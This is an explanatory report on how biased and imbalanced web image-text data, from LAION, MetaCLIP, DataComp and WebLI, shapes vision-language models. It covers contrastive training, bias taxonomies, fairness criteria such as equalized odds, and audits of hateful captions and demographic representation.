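# Biased and imbalanced web data in vision-language models: effects on performance and how far curation helps

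## How vision-language models learn from web data, and what bias in that data means

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together. The two main types are contrastive and generative. A contrastive model, such as OpenAI's CLIP or Google's SigLIP, scores how well an image and a piece of text match. A generative model takes an image, usually with a question about it, and answers in text. Both learn from hundreds of millions to billions of web images, each paired with text that appeared beside it on the page. These collections hold far more of some people, places and things than of others, and they were not designed as a representative sample of the world. Much of the text also describes its image poorly. "Bias" is the usual word for this unevenness, though it covers several faults that need separate names. "Curation" means any choice of which pairs to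 keep, drop, repeat or rewrite before training.

### From a web page to a training pair

Suppose a travel blogger posts a photograph of a woman selling bananas from a street stall. In the page's code, the blogger adds a short description, "bananas at the market", for screen readers and for browsers that fail to load the image. This description is called alt text, and most web datasets use it as the image's caption. Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the public web, saves the page. Someone building a dataset then searches the saved pages for images with alt text and records each image's address alongside its text.

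LAION-400M, released by a volunteer community in 2021, contains about 400 million such pairs. The pages date from between 2014 and 2021, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The builders discarded very short texts and images of extreme size. They also removed duplicates, because a stock photograph can appear on thousands of pages and would otherwise be counted each time.

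CLIP-score filtering, which *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes in detail, removes most of the material. An existing CLIP model turns the image and the text into two lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. LAION's builders dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they had chosen by having people judge examples. For LAION-5B, a larger successor, about 50 billion pairs went into this filter. The finished dataset has 5.85 billion, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), so nearly nine in ten were removed.

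The blogger's photograph might score 0.31 and be kept. If the alt text had been "our second day in Kampala", the filter would probably have removed the pair, though nothing is wrong with the picture or the words. The score is one model's estimate of how well an image and its text match. That model was trained on web data that OpenAI never released, and it may score pictures of some groups higher than others.

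LAION distributes the web addresses of images, not the images themselves, so the dataset shrinks as pages disappear. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels the people in a copy collected in September 2022, which held about 376 million image-text pairs, 90.7% of the original. Two groups that report results on "LAION-400M" may therefore have used slightly different data.

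### How other large datasets differ

OpenAI gave only a short account of how it collected the 400 million image-text pairs behind the first CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. MetaCLIP is Meta's attempt to reproduce that method openly. For *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) compiled a list of 500,000 entries from Wikipedia and from WordNet, a database of English word senses, and looked for them in the alt text of Common Crawl pairs. About half of the English pairs contained at least one entry. When an entry had more than 20,000 matches, they randomly sampled about 20,000 of them. "Photo" had 54 million matches, so a pair that matched only that word had about a 1 in 2,700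 chance of being kept. A pair captioned "photo of an ocarina" is still kept if "ocarina" has fewer than 20,000 matches, because a pair needs to be selected for only one of its entries.

This is a form of concept balancing. It doesn't use a model to check the images, so the selection doesn't depend on an older CLIP, but it also doesn't catch mismatches such as a picture of a bus with the alt text "bananas". *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than 300 languages, with a separate cap for each, because a cap that suits English lets the most common concepts dominate the rare ones in a language with fewer pages.

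*DataComp*, by contrast, relies on CLIP scores. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) found about 88 billion candidate pairs in Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion. They removed sexual and otherwise unsafe material (about 19% of the pairs), dropped near-copies of images in their test sets and blurred faces. They then released a random 12.8 billion of the remaining pairs as CommonPool, a public pool on which other researchers can test filters. Their best selection from it, DataComp-1B, contains 1.4 billion pairs that had a CLIP score in the top 30% and an image resembling something in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Researchers also use ImageNet to evaluate the finished models, so DataComp-1B favours the kinds of things the models are tested on.

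Google's WebLI is the largest and least open of these datasets. In *PaLI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe 10 billion images with 12 billion alt texts in 109 languages, plus 29 billion image-text pairs in which software extracted the text from the image. They trained on only the best-scoring tenth. SigLIP was also trained on WebLI. Google has not released the data, so outsiders can test the models but cannot measure what is in the training data.

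### Contrastive training

Training starts with two untrained networks, an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which turn images and texts into embeddings of the same length. For a batch of three pairs (the banana stall, a dog on a beach and a red bus), the model computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Partway through training, the nine scores might look like this (the numbers are invented).

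| | "bananas at the market" | "dog on a beach" | "red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana photograph | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Dog photograph | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Bus photograph | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

A softmax turns each row into probabilities. For image $x_i$ and text $t_j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs,

$$p(t_j \mid x_i)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x_i),g(t_j))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(f(x_i),g(t_k))/\tau\big)},\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

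The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the text with the best score. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it. At 0.07, the banana photograph's own text has a probability of 0.85, "red bus" 0.10 and "dog on a beach" 0.05. At 0.01, the lowest value they allowed, the same scores give the right text a probability of almost exactly 1.

The loss for this image is the negative logarithm of the right text's probability, here about 0.16. Repeating the calculation down each column measures how well the model matches each text to its image, and the total loss averages the two directions. Each training step then changes both encoders to raise the scores on the diagonal relative to the rest. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) explains that SigLIP instead treats every cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question, which works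 better when batches are small.

CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs in batches of 32,768, so a concept that appears in a million pairs turns up about 82 times in an average batch, while one that appears in a thousand pairs turns up in roughly one batch in twelve. The encoders therefore get far more corrections about the common concept than about the rare one. Because Radford and colleagues passed through the data 32 times, the corrections about the rare concept also come repeatedly from the same thousand images.

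*Generative Models* (2026) points out that the only supervision is which text came with which image. Nothing in the loss separates the object from its surroundings. If most pictures with "bus" in the text show a city street, the street helps to pick the right text, and the encoders will use it. This is a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data without being what makes it right. Printed words are another shortcut. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that more than half of the images in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, contain printed text, and that about 30% of caption words can be read off the image. A model can match many such pairs by reading the words, without recognizing anything else in the picture.

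### From matching to answering

A trained contrastive model can sort images into classes it was never specifically trained to recognise. This is called zero-shot classification, and it uses the formula above with class names in place of the batch's captions. To decide whether a photograph shows a banana, a plantain or a mango, one writes a text for each fruit, such as "A photo of a banana", embeds the three texts, and picks the text with the highest probability. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training photographs.

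The wording of the prompt affects accuracy. Putting "A photo of a…" before the bare class name added 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, and averaging over 80 different phrasings added another 3.5. A bare word can also be ambiguous, as with "crane", which ImageNet uses for both a machine and a bird. A low score for a class can therefore come from its name as well as from how well the model recognizes the object. This problem comes up constantly in tests across cultures, since an English label may be a poor name for a foreign object. Zero-shot use also involves no later training on the task that could correct a fault, so whatever the model absorbed from the web reaches the user directly. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) make this point about spurious correlations in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*.

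Generative models inherit much of this. Chuang and colleagues note that these models widely use CLIP-style image encoders. The encoder turns the image into a sequence of embeddings, which a language model takes in along with the words of the question. Developers then train the combined model on more image-text data. Google's PaLI is an example of this second stage, though its image encoder was trained on images alone rather than contrastively. Chen and colleagues froze the encoder for most of the training and updated the language part on 1.6 billion examples. The tasks included completing an alt text from its first half, writing captions, reading text in the image and answering questions. Web data thus enters a typical generative model through both the encoder and the captions, in addition to whatever the language model had already learned from text, which makes it harder to trace a fault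 in the model's answers to any one source.

### Four faults in the data, and a fifth in the captions

*Noise* is text that does not match its image. Radford and colleagues found that many "titles" in an earlier collection of Flickr photographs were only file names, such as 20160716_113957.JPG, and Xu and colleagues mention "untitled photo". In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched for 4,029 concepts separately in the images and in the texts. The image and text had no concept in common in 5.31% of LAION-400M pairs, compared with 36.48% in a Flickr dataset of 15 million pairs. The low figure for LAION-400M is expected after CLIP-score filtering. It is also rough, because software did the tagging and a pair counts as matched if it agrees on a single concept, even if the rest of the caption is wrong. Noise spread evenly over a dataset mostly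 wastes training, but it becomes a bias when it affects some things or people more than others.

*Imbalance of concepts* means that a few things appear very often and most, known as the long tail, appear rarely. In the pool that Xu and colleagues searched, 3.2% of the 500,000 entries accounted for 94.5% of all matches, and 114,000 had none. These figures somewhat overstate the imbalance among visible things, because the most common entries include words such as "of", "in" and "the". But Udandarao and colleagues counted only concepts from image tests and also found that more than two-thirds of them, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, were very rare relative to the size of the datasets.

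*Representation bias* means that some groups of people appear in the data more often than others. A dataset in which 800 of 1,000 portraits show men has a representation bias, even if its captions describe men and women in the same terms.

*Association bias* concerns what a group appears with in the data. Girrbach and colleagues found that LAION-400M links men, and people whom their classifiers labelled as Black or Middle Eastern, with crime-related content more often than expected from the overall numbers. A dataset can have this bias even when its groups are equal in size, and equalizing them can make it appear. If 40 of the 800 men and 40 of the 200 women in a dataset have the caption "nurse", half of the nurses are women. If the model is then shown each woman's portrait four times, it sees 800 portraits of each gender, but 160 of the 200 nurse captions now belong to women. Whether that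 is worse depends on what the model is for, but anyone who balances either group sizes or associations should check the other.

*Reporting bias* is the tendency to leave out what seems obvious. People who caption a picture of ripe bananas do not write "yellow bananas", but they may write "green bananas" when the fruit is unripe, so the unusual colour can appear more often in the text than the usual one. Similarly, people write "male nurse" and "female engineer" because they find them notable. A blogger's caption for a photograph of a woman at a stall may not mention her at all. Selecting different images will not fix this unless someone also rewrites the captions. Reporting bias also makes counts based on text alone misleading. A search of alt text for women would miss that photograph, and so would a method like MetaCLIP's, which balances only what the writer mentioned. Girrbach and colleagues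 labelled the images directly because alt text contains too little information about who is in them.

### Two measures of an uneven model

Average accuracy can hide a failure on one kind of image. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. In the usual setting the groups combine the right answer with a feature that ought not to matter. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the irrelevant feature is gender. That gives four groups, of which blond men are the rarest. If $D_g$ is the set of test images in group $g$, with correct answers $y$, and $h(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$, then

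$$\mathrm{WGA}=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y].$$

The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose four groups of equal size score 95%, 90%, 88% and 40%. The average is about 78%, and the worst-group accuracy is 40%. If the weak group made up only 1% of the test images and the others 33% each, the average would rise above 90%, but the worst-group accuracy would still be 40%.

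The measure covers only the groups that the testers thought to label. The worst group is also often small, which makes its score imprecise. With 100 images, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

The embedding association test does not involve right and wrong answers. It asks whether a model places one group closer than another to a set of words or images. Researchers first devised it for word embeddings and later carried it over to images. Take the embeddings of two sets of pictures, say $X$ of women and $Y$ of men, and of two sets of words, say $A$ about family and $B$ about careers. For each picture $w$, compute how much closer it lies to the family words than to the career words, then compare the groups:

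$$s(w)=\bar c_A(w)-\bar c_B(w),\qquad d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\bar c_A(w)$ and $\bar c_B(w)$ are the picture's average cosine similarities to the family words and the career words, $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the averages of $s$ for the women's and the men's pictures, and $\sigma$ is the spread of $s$. In words, $d$ is the difference between the two groups' average leaning towards family words, divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of that leaning over all the pictures. Zero means no difference, and a positive value means the women's pictures lean more towards family. If the women average 0.02, the men −0.01 and the spread is 0.03, then $d$ is 1, which researchers usually call a large effect. A gap of 0.03 in cosine similarity is tiny, but dividing by the spread gives a large $d$ when a small gap is consistent across pictures. A large $d$ therefore doesn't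 show that the gap ever changes an answer that a user sees. The result also depends on which words the tester chose for the lists.

### Showing that the data is the cause

Researchers can count the people and objects in a dataset without training a model, and they can measure a model's worst-group accuracy without seeing its training data. If both kinds of study find unevenness in the same place, that still doesn't show that the dataset caused it in the model. Girrbach and colleagues write that this connection had largely been "an assumption rather than a measurement". The rest of this report examines how much of a model's unevenness comes from its data, and how much of it goes away when someone changes the data.

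Suppose a dataset holds few photographs of kitchens in Burundi, and a model trained on it often fails to recognise stoves there. The shortage may be the reason, but the test photographs may also be darker, "stove" may be the wrong word for what they show, or the model may be too small to learn unusual stoves from any number of examples. The most helpful test would be to train two models in the same way on data that differ only in the number of such kitchens, then test both on the same pictures. Inspecting the dataset or the model more closely will not identify the cause. Gadre and colleagues built DataComp for comparisons of this general kind, in which the training code and the amount of computing stay fixed and only the dataset changes. A single run at their largest scale took 81 hours on 512 graphics processors. Few groups can pay for many runs of that size, and much of the evidence comes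 from smaller models or from models that others had already trained.

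## What surveys of bias in machine learning data establish

Researchers have published surveys of biased data since before vision-language models existed. These surveys show which faults people have looked for and which remedies they have tried. The surveys are a poor guide to the size of any effect, because the studies they collect used different models, data and measures. They also cannot show what caused an effect unless one of the underlying studies did.

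Several surveys cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Fabbrizzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on bias in visual datasets*, discuss it under "selection bias". They report that error rates for dark-skinned people could be 18 times those for light-skinned people, and that darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two public face datasets. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, cite the same percentages under "evaluation bias", because developers used those datasets as tests, and failures on so few dark-skinned women would barely affect the results. Both readings are reasonable, but neither percentage describes the companies' training data, so the study can't show how much of the error came from a shortage of dark-skinned faces in training.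 Fabbrizzi and colleagues also cite work suggesting that some groups would stay harder to recognise even with balanced data, for example because their hairstyles or make-up vary more.

### Telling datasets apart

Torralba and Efros (2011) set out the oldest framework in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known datasets and trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. The best version was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. With five datasets and images cropped to show only cars, the classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, partly because one dataset favoured side views and another favoured racing cars.

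Torralba and Efros found that car classifiers had an average precision (a score that rewards finding the cars without false alarms) of 53.4% on images from the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on images from other datasets. They suspected four causes: which images get into a dataset, how photographers tend to frame things, how people label them, and which pictures serve as examples of "everything else". They measured only the last separately. They also pointed out that nobody can directly measure how far a dataset is from the real visual world, because the sample of the world used for comparison would be another dataset.

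Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test of identifying which dataset an image came from, using a modern network and three much larger collections: YFCC (from Flickr), CC (from the wider web) and DataComp. The network was right 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing, and even a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, they divided a single dataset at random into pretend datasets. The network then learned no general pattern and could at best memorise images. The real collections therefore differ, but it is less clear how.

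Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, think that networks tell the collections apart mostly by image size. Shrinking every picture to the same dimensions leaves faint traces of its original resolution, and the collections differ in their typical resolutions. When they gave the trained networks meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. They then used the image model DINOv2 to group real images by content, and the groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time. They conclude that the collections differ far less in content than Liu and He's result suggests.

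The texture results are good evidence that resolution inflates the 84.7% accuracy. The grouping is weaker evidence that the content is alike, because it picks up only the strongest divisions among images. Two collections with the same subjects in different proportions would score near chance but could still produce quite different models. A simple classifier that Saleknia and Sabokrou trained on the same DINOv2 features reached 67%, although it may have used some traces of resolution. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports that, in experiments on transformed images, both visual structure and meaning helped identify which dataset an image came from.

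Liu and He also tried the game with all 20 combinations of three datasets from a set of six, and accuracy fell below 80% only in the four that included both DataComp and LAION. Both datasets come from Common Crawl and went through CLIP-based filtering. If they share a stereotype, telling them apart will not reveal it. Liu and He distinguish the bias the game measures from social bias, noting that a dataset of indoor furniture is mostly free of social bias but represents the world very badly.

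### Sorting faults by where they arise

Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical projects in which adding data about women has different results. In the first, a medical researcher finds that a model misses heart attacks in women. Adding more records of women improves the model because the original data included too few. In the second, a colleague finds that a hiring model underrates women, but adding more women's applications changes nothing. The model was trained on human ratings that undervalued women, and the new applications came with the same kind of ratings.

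They distinguish seven sources of harm by stage. *Historical bias* is already in the world, and a perfect sample would reproduce it. *Representation bias* comes from who or what gets sampled, and *measurement bias* from features or labels that are poor stand-ins for what one wants to know. *Aggregation bias* comes from using one model for groups that need different treatment, and *learning bias* from a training method that widens existing gaps. *Evaluation bias* comes from unrepresentative tests, and *deployment bias* from using a system for something other than its intended purpose. In slightly simplified notation, the first part of the process is

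$$(X_N,Y_N)\ \xrightarrow{\ s\ }\ (X_n,Y_n)\ \xrightarrow{\ r,\,t\ }\ (X'_n,Y'_n).$$

Here $X_N$ and $Y_N$ are the true features and labels of the whole population, $s$ selects a sample of size $n$, and $r$ and $t$ map the true features and labels to the recorded ones. Collecting more data changes only $s$. In the hiring example the fault was in $t$, so more data of the same kind could not help. For web data, $s$ covers which photographs people post and which pairs a filter keeps, while $t$ covers what the page's author typed as alt text. Filtering and concept balancing therefore change $s$, and rewriting captions changes $t$.

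*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) arranges biases around a loop in which data shape the algorithm, the algorithm shapes what users do, and users produce the next round of data. For example, a search engine's top results attract more clicks, which help keep them at the top. An early version lists 23 types of bias, from historical bias to funding bias, and some overlap heavily. The survey is more useful as a catalogue than as a way of diagnosing a particular dataset.

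Schemes also differ in how they name and classify biases. Mehrabi and colleagues use "reporting bias" as another name for measurement bias, which is broader than the habit of leaving out the obvious. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) notes that researchers usually class evaluation bias as a problem with algorithms, while ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report on AI bias, classes it as a problem with data. Adding up "data bias" papers across surveys may therefore combine counts of different things.

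Fabbrizzi and colleagues cover only images and video, and divide bias into three categories. *Selection bias* is any disparity or association that arises from how subjects get into a dataset. *Framing bias* comes from how someone composed or edited the picture. In one study they cite, 59% of the obese people in US online news photographs had their heads cropped out, compared with 6% of other people. *Label bias* covers wrong labels and poorly defined categories, such as race. Fabbrizzi and colleagues exclude historical discrimination.

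### One set of photographs under two schemes

Suppose a curator collects 1,000 web photographs with the caption "nurse", and 970 of them show women. Suppose also that nine in ten nurses in the countries concerned are women, so a faithful sample would contain about 900. Most of the hospitals are in North America and Europe, the men tend to hold equipment while the women hold patients' hands, and some of the women are in fact doctors. (All of these details are invented.)

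| Fault | Suresh and Guttag | Fabbrizzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Women would be 900 of 1,000 even in a faithful sample | Historical bias | Out of scope |
| There are 70 more women than that | Representation bias | Selection bias |
| Most hospitals are in North America and Europe | Representation bias | Selection bias |
| Men hold equipment, women hold hands | Historical or representation bias | Framing bias |
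| Some "nurses" are doctors | Measurement bias | Label bias |

The schemes use different names but agree on the extra 70 women, the hospitals and the doctors. They disagree about the other 900 women. A curator who looked only for selection, framing and label bias might reduce the number of women to 900 and stop there. Suresh and Guttag would still ask whether a model that learns "nurses are women" could do harm. They suggest that deliberately over- or under-sampling may counter historical bias, which here would mean including a larger share of male nurses than the workforce has. This would make the dataset less faithful to the world, and whether it is a good idea depends on the use.

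The two schemes also classify the equipment and the hand-holding differently. Suresh and Guttag have no category for composition, so anyone using their scheme has to decide whether the pictures reflect a real division of work or a photographer's cliché. Fabbrizzi and colleagues can call it framing, which makes it easier to see that equalising the number of men and women would leave the poses as they were. In a newer paper, summarised by the University of the Bundeswehr Munich in *Paper accepted in AI & Society journal* (2026), the same group argues that framing bias is built into image datasets and is not a sampling accident.

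The faults also overlap. The mistaken captions brought the women doctors into the collection, so some of the extra 70 may be the result of bad labels. The curator can't tell this from the count alone and would have to find out who the women are. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that different types of bias can leave very similar effects in data, so naming the type depends on prior assumptions.

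### The dispute over the word "bias"

The table does not show who is worse off because of these photographs. In 2020 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and criticised many of them for measuring something and calling it bias without explaining who would be harmed, or how. In the nurse example, a recruitment tool might rank male nurses lower, which is an *allocative harm* because it withholds an opportunity. An image search that returns only women reinforces a stereotype, which is a *representational harm*. Measuring only the embeddings of "nurse" and "woman" does not show that either harm occurs.

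The criticism does not seem to have changed the field much. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from ten years of research and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. More than half of these appeared in the most recent five years, after Blodgett's review, though the abstract puts the count at 94 of 155 and the introduction at 74 of 136. These counts don't show that practice got worse, because the number of papers on the subject also rose steeply. Judging that would require the share of each year's papers that gave a broader definition.

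Among the surveys, Suresh and Guttag come closest to meeting the objection. They call "bias" a heavily overloaded term, keep it mainly because others use it, and tie each type of bias to a way a system can do harm. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, also name allocative and representational harms, but they define social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, "usually in a way considered to be unfair", without specifying who considers it unfair. Fabbrizzi and colleagues focus on discrimination, yet their definition of selection bias would also cover a dataset with too many side views of cars. Ghosh and Wilson would use "bias" only for a leaning and "harm" for a bad consequence for someone. This seems the most workable choice for web data, where many imbalances, such as too few pictures of ocarinas, do little harm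 to anyone.

The recent reviews also show which topics researchers have studied most. Of the 189 papers Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 151 dealt with gender, 57 with race or ethnicity and 25 with nationality. Only 20 recommended ways to apply their findings in real systems. The papers came from language, fairness and general AI venues rather than the main computer-vision conferences, so the proportions may differ for work on images. In a neighbouring field, *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) covers 95 papers, of which 64 address bias in models and 34 address bias in data, with some counted under both. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) similarly found that recent work had focused more on fairness than on the sources of bias. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) still describes the biases of models that take images as far less examined than those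 of text-only models. Many published studies thus examine gender gaps in what models produce, but far fewer trace those gaps to the data.

### Fairness criteria made for fixed labels

Fairness criteria are an attempt to say exactly when unequal treatment counts as unfair. Lee and colleagues set out the usual ones for a model that gives a yes-or-no answer $\hat Y$ about people from two groups, $Z=0$ and $Z=1$, where $Y$ is the right answer. *Demographic parity* requires the model to say yes equally often for both groups:

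$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Z=0)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Z=1).$$

*Equalized odds* requires this separately among the people for whom yes is right and those for whom it is wrong:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Z=0,\,Y=y)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Z=1,\,Y=y),\qquad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

If a dataset has photographs of 100 women, 60 of them nurses, and 100 men, 20 of them nurses, a perfect nurse detector labels 60% of the women and 20% of the men as nurses. It satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity. Labeling 40% of each group as nurses would satisfy demographic parity, but the detector would have to miss 20 women who are nurses and mislabel 20 men who are not. Lee and colleagues prefer equalized odds for this reason. Fabbrizzi and colleagues cite a review of more than 20 fairness criteria, many of them incompatible with one another.

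Both formulas assume that the possible answers are fixed in advance. A contrastive model has an open vocabulary, so the user can supply any list of texts, and the model's choice depends on the whole list. Suppose a photograph of a woman in scrubs scores 0.27 with "a nurse" and 0.25 with "a doctor". The model picks "a nurse", but if the user adds "a health worker" and it scores 0.29, the model picks that instead. If the new text scored highest for every photograph, the model would label nobody a nurse. Both groups would then have a rate of zero, and the model would satisfy both criteria with no change to its embeddings.

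Equalized odds also requires the correct label $Y$, but web images come only with alt text. If captions often call women doctors "nurses", a model that repeats the mistake will look accurate. The metric needs group labels too, but Lee and colleagues point out that annotators are guessing the gender or race of people in a photograph unless those people have described themselves.

Lee and colleagues cite work in which image searches using CLIP returned unequal numbers of men and women for neutral queries such as "a person is cooking". If every picture in a collection shows someone cooking, every picture is a correct match, and equalized odds is then equivalent to demographic parity, which means that each man and each woman has the same chance of appearing. In a collection of 800 men and 200 women, a page of ten results that meets this criterion has eight men and two women. A user who expected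 five of each would call that biased, and neither formula settles whether results should match the collection or be split evenly.

Mehrabi and colleagues list ten definitions of fairness, including some that do not compare group rates, but these also have problems. One requires similar predictions for similar individuals, which depends on a measure of similarity. A contrastive model supplies such a measure, but the model is what is being tested. Another, *counterfactual fairness*, asks whether the answer would stay the same if the person belonged to a different group. Changing "the woman is shopping" to "the man is shopping" alters only the person's gender. Lee and colleagues explain that gender cannot be changed this cleanly in a photograph, and that the background may affect the model's answer more than the person's gender does.

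Lee and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic* measures of bias, such as embedding association tests, from *extrinsic* measures, which assess gaps between groups in a task such as captioning. They report that bias in embeddings often does not carry over to tasks, and that researchers disagree about whether it is worth removing for its own sake. For extrinsic tests, the practical solution is to choose the photographs, group labels and list of texts beforehand. Equalized odds is then meaningful, but only for that list. The gap measured with "nurse" and "doctor" may differ in size from the gap measured with "carer" and "surgeon".

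## Audits of web datasets and how closely models repeat them

An audit counts what is in a dataset, usually by labelling a sample with software or paid annotators. Most audits of very large image-text datasets cover LAION's, because LAION published its links and captions while OpenAI and Google kept theirs private. The early audits examined mainly the data. Girrbach and colleagues also compared their counts with the behaviour of models trained on LAION-400M or similar data, which gives a first estimate of how closely a model follows its training data.

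### Hateful text and abuse material

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M soon after its release and found pornography, depictions of rape, racist slurs and crude stereotypes. Their findings showed that LAION's filters had let such material through, but not how much.

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) measured hateful language in 16 million captions from LAION-400M and LAION-2B. They used pysentimiento, software that detects racism and misogyny, to give each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. At least one score exceeded 0.5 in 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-2B captions, a relative rise of about 15%. They report a more cautious 12%, which compares the bottom of the LAION-2B confidence interval with the top of the LAION-400M interval.

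Birhane and colleagues attribute the rise to scale, but they note that it may also have come from LAION loosening its CLIP-score threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. The software also flags a wide range of text as hateful. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a political headline about taxes and illegal immigrants, and 0.97 to a caption that reads like pornography. When Girrbach and colleagues later ran it on all of LAION-400M, they got similar rates and noticed that many of the highest scores went to sexual content.

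LAION supplies a safety score for each image, calculated from the image alone. Among the sampled LAION-2B pairs that passed at the recommended threshold, 0.24% still had text that was probably hateful, compared with 0.344% in the whole sample. Few images fail the filter, so roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions would stay in the dataset. Some described sexual violence against women but accompanied harmless pictures, so no image-only filter could catch them.

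*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. LAION (2024) reports that it checked the dataset against child-protection organisations' lists of known material, removed 2,236 matching links and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs.

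### Who appears in an uncurated dataset

Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, examined a sample of 35,347 people in Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million web images with alt text. Three crowd workers judged each person's age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity from a cropped picture, so that the surroundings would not sway them. By majority vote, they classed 63.6% as men, 35.1% as women and 62.5% as White. White men appeared 13,651 times and Black women 823 times.

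The sample also has association biases between gender and activity. About 27% of the men were playing sport, compared with 5% of the women, and 21% of the men were posing, compared with 43% of the women.

The workers agreed closely on gender but much less on ethnicity and skin tone. Garcia and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 for gender, 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.24 for skin tone on a six-step scale. Nearly three-quarters of the workers were from the United States, so even the moderate agreement on ethnicity may partly reflect a shared American way of classifying people.

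Garcia and colleagues conclude that Conceptual Captions, which was crawled from the web, is less balanced than MSCOCO, an older and smaller dataset with captions written by people. The gap between men and women was 28.5 percentage points in Conceptual Captions and 23.7 in MSCOCO. But 29% of the people in MSCOCO had neither label, which shrinks any gap measured in points. Measured as a ratio, the comparison reverses, with 2.0 men for every woman in MSCOCO and 1.8 in Conceptual Captions. The comparison of skin tones also reverses, with 7.5 lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned person in MSCOCO and 5.1 in Conceptual Captions. Both datasets are clearly unbalanced, but these ratios don't support the idea that crawling the web made the imbalance worse.

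A group's share of the images also poorly predicted how well a model handled that group. Garcia and colleagues gave OpenAI's CLIP 4,614 images and checked whether it ranked each image's own caption first. It succeeded for 44.0% of the pictures of babies and children but 27.3% of those of adults, who were far more common. Perhaps captions that mention a baby are easier to pick out. The test also can't show whether frequency in the training data matters, because CLIP was trained on OpenAI's private data, not on Conceptual Captions.

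### Labelling 200 million people

Using software instead of crowd workers let Girrbach and colleagues label all of LAION-400M. An object detector drew about 277 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels did not reliably match human labels. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images.

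For gender, they had three generative vision-language models label 3 million of the boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. They chose 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a smaller SigLIP classifier that labelled the rest of the dataset. To choose training examples for race and ethnicity, they first searched the captions for country names and related words, then kept a box only if all three models gave the label that the caption suggested. For example, a person in a picture captioned "wedding in India" became a training example for South Asian only if all three models gave that label.

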